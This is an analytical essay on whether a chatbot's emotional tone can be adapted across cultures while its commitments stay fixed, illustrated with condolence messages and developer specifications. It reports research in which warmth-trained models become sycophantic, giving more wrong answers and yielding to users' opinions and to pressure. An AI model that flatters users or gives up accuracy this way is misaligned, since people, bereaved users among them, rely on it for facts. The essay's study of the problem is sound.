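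A more serious worry is that users will choose a chatbot that flatters them. Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM project, and three colleagues address this kind of problem in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models* (2024). They expect personalised models to be more useful and to reflect a wider range of values, but warn of over-reliance, profiling people as members of a group, and polarisation. They propose that governments set limits nobody can change, that companies add their own, and that users adjust the model only within both. Rosa could then ask for as much sympathy as she likes, but could not set the model to agree that the hospital murdered her father when the records show otherwise.

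Choice was meant to replace the company's judgement, and these limits bring that judgement back, but only for a small part of the model's behaviour. The company can also publish the limits.

### Can the same character take different forms?

Keeping the commitments and varying the expression seems to combine the advantages of the other options. It also looks like a contradiction, because a model's emotional character is how it tends to express emotion. If that changes from Rosa to Helen, it is unclear what has stayed the same.

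One answer is the emotion that each of them perceives. Suppose that both women judge how caring a condolence message is from the number of sentences that express sympathy, s, and the number that offer practical help, h, but weight them differently:

- Rosa: care = 1.0·s + 0.2·h
- Helen: care = 0.2·s + 1.0·h

The weights are invented. For messages of four sentences, they give:

| Message | Care that Rosa perceives | Care that Helen perceives |
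|---|---|---|
| Three sentences of sympathy, one of help | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Two of each | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| One of sympathy, three of help | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The message Rosa finds most caring is the one Helen finds coldest, and vice versa. Both women perceive 3.2 units of care if the model sends each the message that suits her, but only 2.4 if it sends both the compromise. In this case "same character, different expression" is coherent, and identical wording would treat the two women differently. Rosa might read, "I'm so sorry. You must miss him terribly. Please tell me about him if you'd like to. I can help with the funeral whenever you're ready." Helen might read, "I'm sorry for your loss. I can draft the death notice tonight. I can also list the offices you need to call. The funeral director will handle some of these if you ask."

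Checking that a real model achieves this is harder, because the developer would have to compare Rosa's 3.2 with Helen's, and scores from different groups are not comparable if one group habitually scores higher. The developer can find out which message people in each group think is the most caring. That is enough to choose the message, but it does not prove that the two groups perceive the same amount of care.

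The example also assumes that Helen and Rosa read emotion differently. Suppose instead that Helen perceives as much sympathy in Rosa's message as Rosa does, but thinks a machine should express half as much. If the model does so for Helen, she perceives less sympathy than Rosa, and the developer can no longer claim that the perceived emotion is constant. The developer has adopted Helen's norm, as it would by letting her choose a character or giving her a cultural version.

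We might still say that a doctor who hugs one widow and shakes another's hand has the same character, because she cares about both and shows it in the way each would welcome. With a model, it is a disputed question whether there is any concern behind the words. A developer who wants to claim that the character is the same therefore has to point to things the model reliably does. In the case of bereavement, it could require that the model always

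- acknowledges the loss before turning to paperwork,
- gives the same facts about the funeral, the law and the person's own health,
- never claims to have lost a father itself, and
- drops the subject when the user asks it to.

Both messages above pass this test, but a reply to Helen that went straight to the death certificate would fail it, even if she preferred that reply.

A list of emotional behaviors meant to suit everyone allows any response if it is vague ("respond appropriately"), and imposes somebody's norms if it is specific. Even acknowledging a bereaved user's loss is not neutral, since Americans and Germans disagree about how directly a sympathy card should mention pain. The best answer to these objections is to keep the list short, ask people in many countries to look for cases where it fails, and admit that some items impose a norm. For example, many people regard a white lie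 to the bereaved as good manners. A developer that forbids its model to tell one overrides their norm, but can defend this by pointing out that people rely on the model for facts.

The model also has to infer which kind of reader it is addressing. Nationality is a poor guide, but the user's message may be a better one. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user announces in capitals and drawn-out letters that she is going to be a lawyer. OpenAI approves a reply that matches her excitement and rejects one that congratulates her and then asks if she is ready for the work. Matching her tone doesn't require assumptions about her culture. This works less well for grief, because "my father died on Sunday" could come from Rosa or Helen, and someone who writes little may still feel a great deal. It would be absurd to ask a mourner how much sympathy she wants, but the model could start with the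 compromise message and adjust to her reply.

### Does a warmer tone cost accuracy?

If warmth affects accuracy, a developer can't give Rosa a warmer model than Helen and still promise both the same facts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that it does, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content, and trained five models on the result. They then tested the original and warm models on questions with checkable answers.

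The warm models had higher error rates on every test, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after controlling for differences between models and tasks. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, as does the abstract of the Nature version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Those figures presumably describe particular models or conditions.

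The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. If a developer gave one culture the warm model and another the original, users in the first culture who expressed sadness would get about 12 more wrong answers in every hundred on questions like these, so the choice of warmth would affect equal treatment as well as taste.

To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. Accuracy also fell when they instructed two models to be warm without training them, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

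A later study disputes the explanation. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three smaller models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source. One copy of each model learned from the original replies, one from warm rewrites, and one from rewrites whose tone depended on the topic. Several of their tests also appear in the earlier study. Averaging the published scores for three of these (trivia, common misconceptions and medical questions) gives the following changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

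| Training replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tone | −4.3 | −5.7 | −9.0 | −6.3 |
| Warm | −6.0 | −6.3 | −5.3 | −5.9 |
| Tone adapted to topic | −3.7 | −5.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |

Training on warm replies did about as much damage as in the earlier study, but so did training on the original replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from training on casual conversations that differ from the test questions.

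This does not explain why the cold models in the earlier study did not get worse. They were much larger (32 and 70 billion parameters, against 8 billion for Llama and Qwen) and were trained on a tenth as many conversations, so they may have been less prone to forgetting. The controls also differ. In the earlier study, the cold and warm replies were both rewrites, while Shi and colleagues compared warm rewrites with untouched originals. If rewriting also improved the answers, that could have hidden harm from warmth. The obvious next step is to train a large model on cold, neutral and warm rewrites by the same writer.

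A second experiment by Shi and colleagues comes closer to this. They had GPT-4o answer the same 4,803 prompts twice, once warmly throughout and once in a tone that suited the task: direct for mathematics, firm when a user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. This time the warm version did almost no harm to trivia and misconception scores, but it made all three models worse on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Honesty fell from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.22 for Qwen and from 0.68 to 0.55 for DeepSeek. With the adapted tone, Llama scored 0.42, Qwen 0.51 and DeepSeek 0.62.

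The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The adapted replies also contained firm corrections, which may have taught the models to disagree regardless of tone. Still, the adapted models were more honest than the uniformly warm ones in all six comparisons across the two experiments. In the first experiment, however, their counselling replies scored lower for empathy than those of the untrained models. Even the best of the adapted Llama models agreed with the user's opinion in more than 90% of the sycophancy questions.

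Both studies leave open whether a model can be caring without being warm in the sense they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with a formula that, in simplified form, is

warmth = log P(text after "The friend said") − log P(text after "The stranger said")

The probabilities come from GPT-2, an old model trained on English text, so a reply counts as warm if it resembles how friends talk in English. Helen's message about the death notice would probably score low, although she finds it caring. If the loss of accuracy comes from talking like a close friend, who may not want to contradict someone in distress, a more restrained form of care might avoid it. Nobody seems to have tested this. Shi and colleagues varied the tone by topic, not by culture.

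### What do OpenAI and Anthropic aim for?

OpenAI used to describe the tone it wanted. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* called the default style warm, empathetic and helpful, and said it could be adapted. The October 2025 version added that the model should sound like a colleague, not a close friend.

That version also ranked its principles by how easily others could override them. "Be warm" was a guideline, the weakest kind, which gave way to cues such as the user's own style. The section with an example about a user grieving for his father was one level higher, where only an explicit instruction could change the default. OpenAI promised that localisation in ChatGPT would never override anything above a guideline, except to comply with the law. This implies that localisation could make ChatGPT less warm in Finland, but not less considerate towards a Finnish mourner. Companies that build products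 on OpenAI's models do not have to follow this rule, so a Finnish firm could change the higher-level default too.

The example about grief shows how hard it is to separate commitments from expression. In the reply OpenAI approves, the model sympathises at length, suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal or planting a tree, and offers to listen. In the reply it rejects, the model tells the user that his friends are not therapists and that he can either dwell on his loss or move on. Nearly everyone would prefer the first reply, but a model that learned from this pair would also learn that caring means encouraging people to talk about their feelings. That is one culture's way of caring, and perhaps not the way of Helen's culture.

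In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed most of the detailed style guidance, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. It is not obvious which norms are relevant for the Brazilian nurse in Tokyo.

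The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI drew the line between commitments and expression in the wrong place. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he notes that a section called "Love humanity" disappeared along with the style guidance, and objects that loving humanity is not a style. Separating commitments from expression requires such decisions, and this one treated as style something that many people would call a commitment. He also reports that the Spec's red-line principles, including the limit on localisation, are unchanged.

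KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the new Spec's rules about guessing what users want. The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, should not treat a single request as a lasting preference, and should never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. It should also answer truthfully when users ask how it used what it knows about them. These rules would limit the damage from cultural stereotypes. If ChatGPT decided from Helen's surname that she wanted restraint, she could find out and correct it if she thought to ask.

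Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closest to endorsing one character expressed in different ways. Anthropic wants Claude to adapt its tone to the setting while keeping the same values and personality, like an actor who plays different parts. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, but to avoid even the white lies that many people consider polite. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules for action.

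These are statements of intent, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). ChatGPT's tone already varies between users, though not for cultural reasons. On the day the new Spec came out, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for Free, Go and signed-out users, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. It did not change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

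### Who should decide?

Philosophers who write about AI alignment have mostly discussed moral disagreement, but their arguments apply to emotional norms too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that people need fair principles they can all endorse even if they disagree about which values are true. He considers three ways to find them: looking for principles that different traditions already share, asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and combining people's views by a method such as voting.

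The first method could produce a short list of commitments, since few traditions would approve of mocking a mourner. Voting on a single tone would mostly give the majority what it wants. The second method is the most helpful for the rest of the model's behaviour. People who did not know whether they would be Rosa or Helen would be unlikely to agree to a character that suits whichever group supplied more ratings. They would probably accept adaptation if the model usually guessed right and they could easily correct it. If it guessed right only 56% of the time, they might well prefer the compromise message.

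Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), distinguish three ways a model can accommodate disagreement. It can present the range of reasonable answers, take on whichever perspective a user asks for, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population. Presenting a range works well when Helen wants to write a sympathy card, because the model can offer her three drafts, but it makes no sense when she needs sympathy herself. If the model matched a population's proportions, chance would determine whether she got an effusive message. The remaining option is steering the model towards the person, which is compatible with user choice, cultural versions and shared commitments, but not with a fixed tone for everyone.

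Gabriel and Geoff Keeling go further in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that following people's intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, is an incomplete target for AI, and that developers have not properly justified it to the people it affects. They think the right target is whatever principles come out of a fair process. Condolences illustrate why following intentions is incomplete. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its Spec, but a woman who writes that her father has died may have no intention about the tone of the reply.

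OpenAI has taken some steps towards such a process. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and that they largely agreed with the Spec. OpenAI has also invited the public to say where they disagree with the new version. But people who agree that a chatbot should act with care may have different replies in mind. Rosa and Helen could both vote for the principle and each be dismayed by the message it produces for the other. A consultation about emotional character would have to show people actual replies in their own language, and ask how much care each one expresses and whether that is the right amount.
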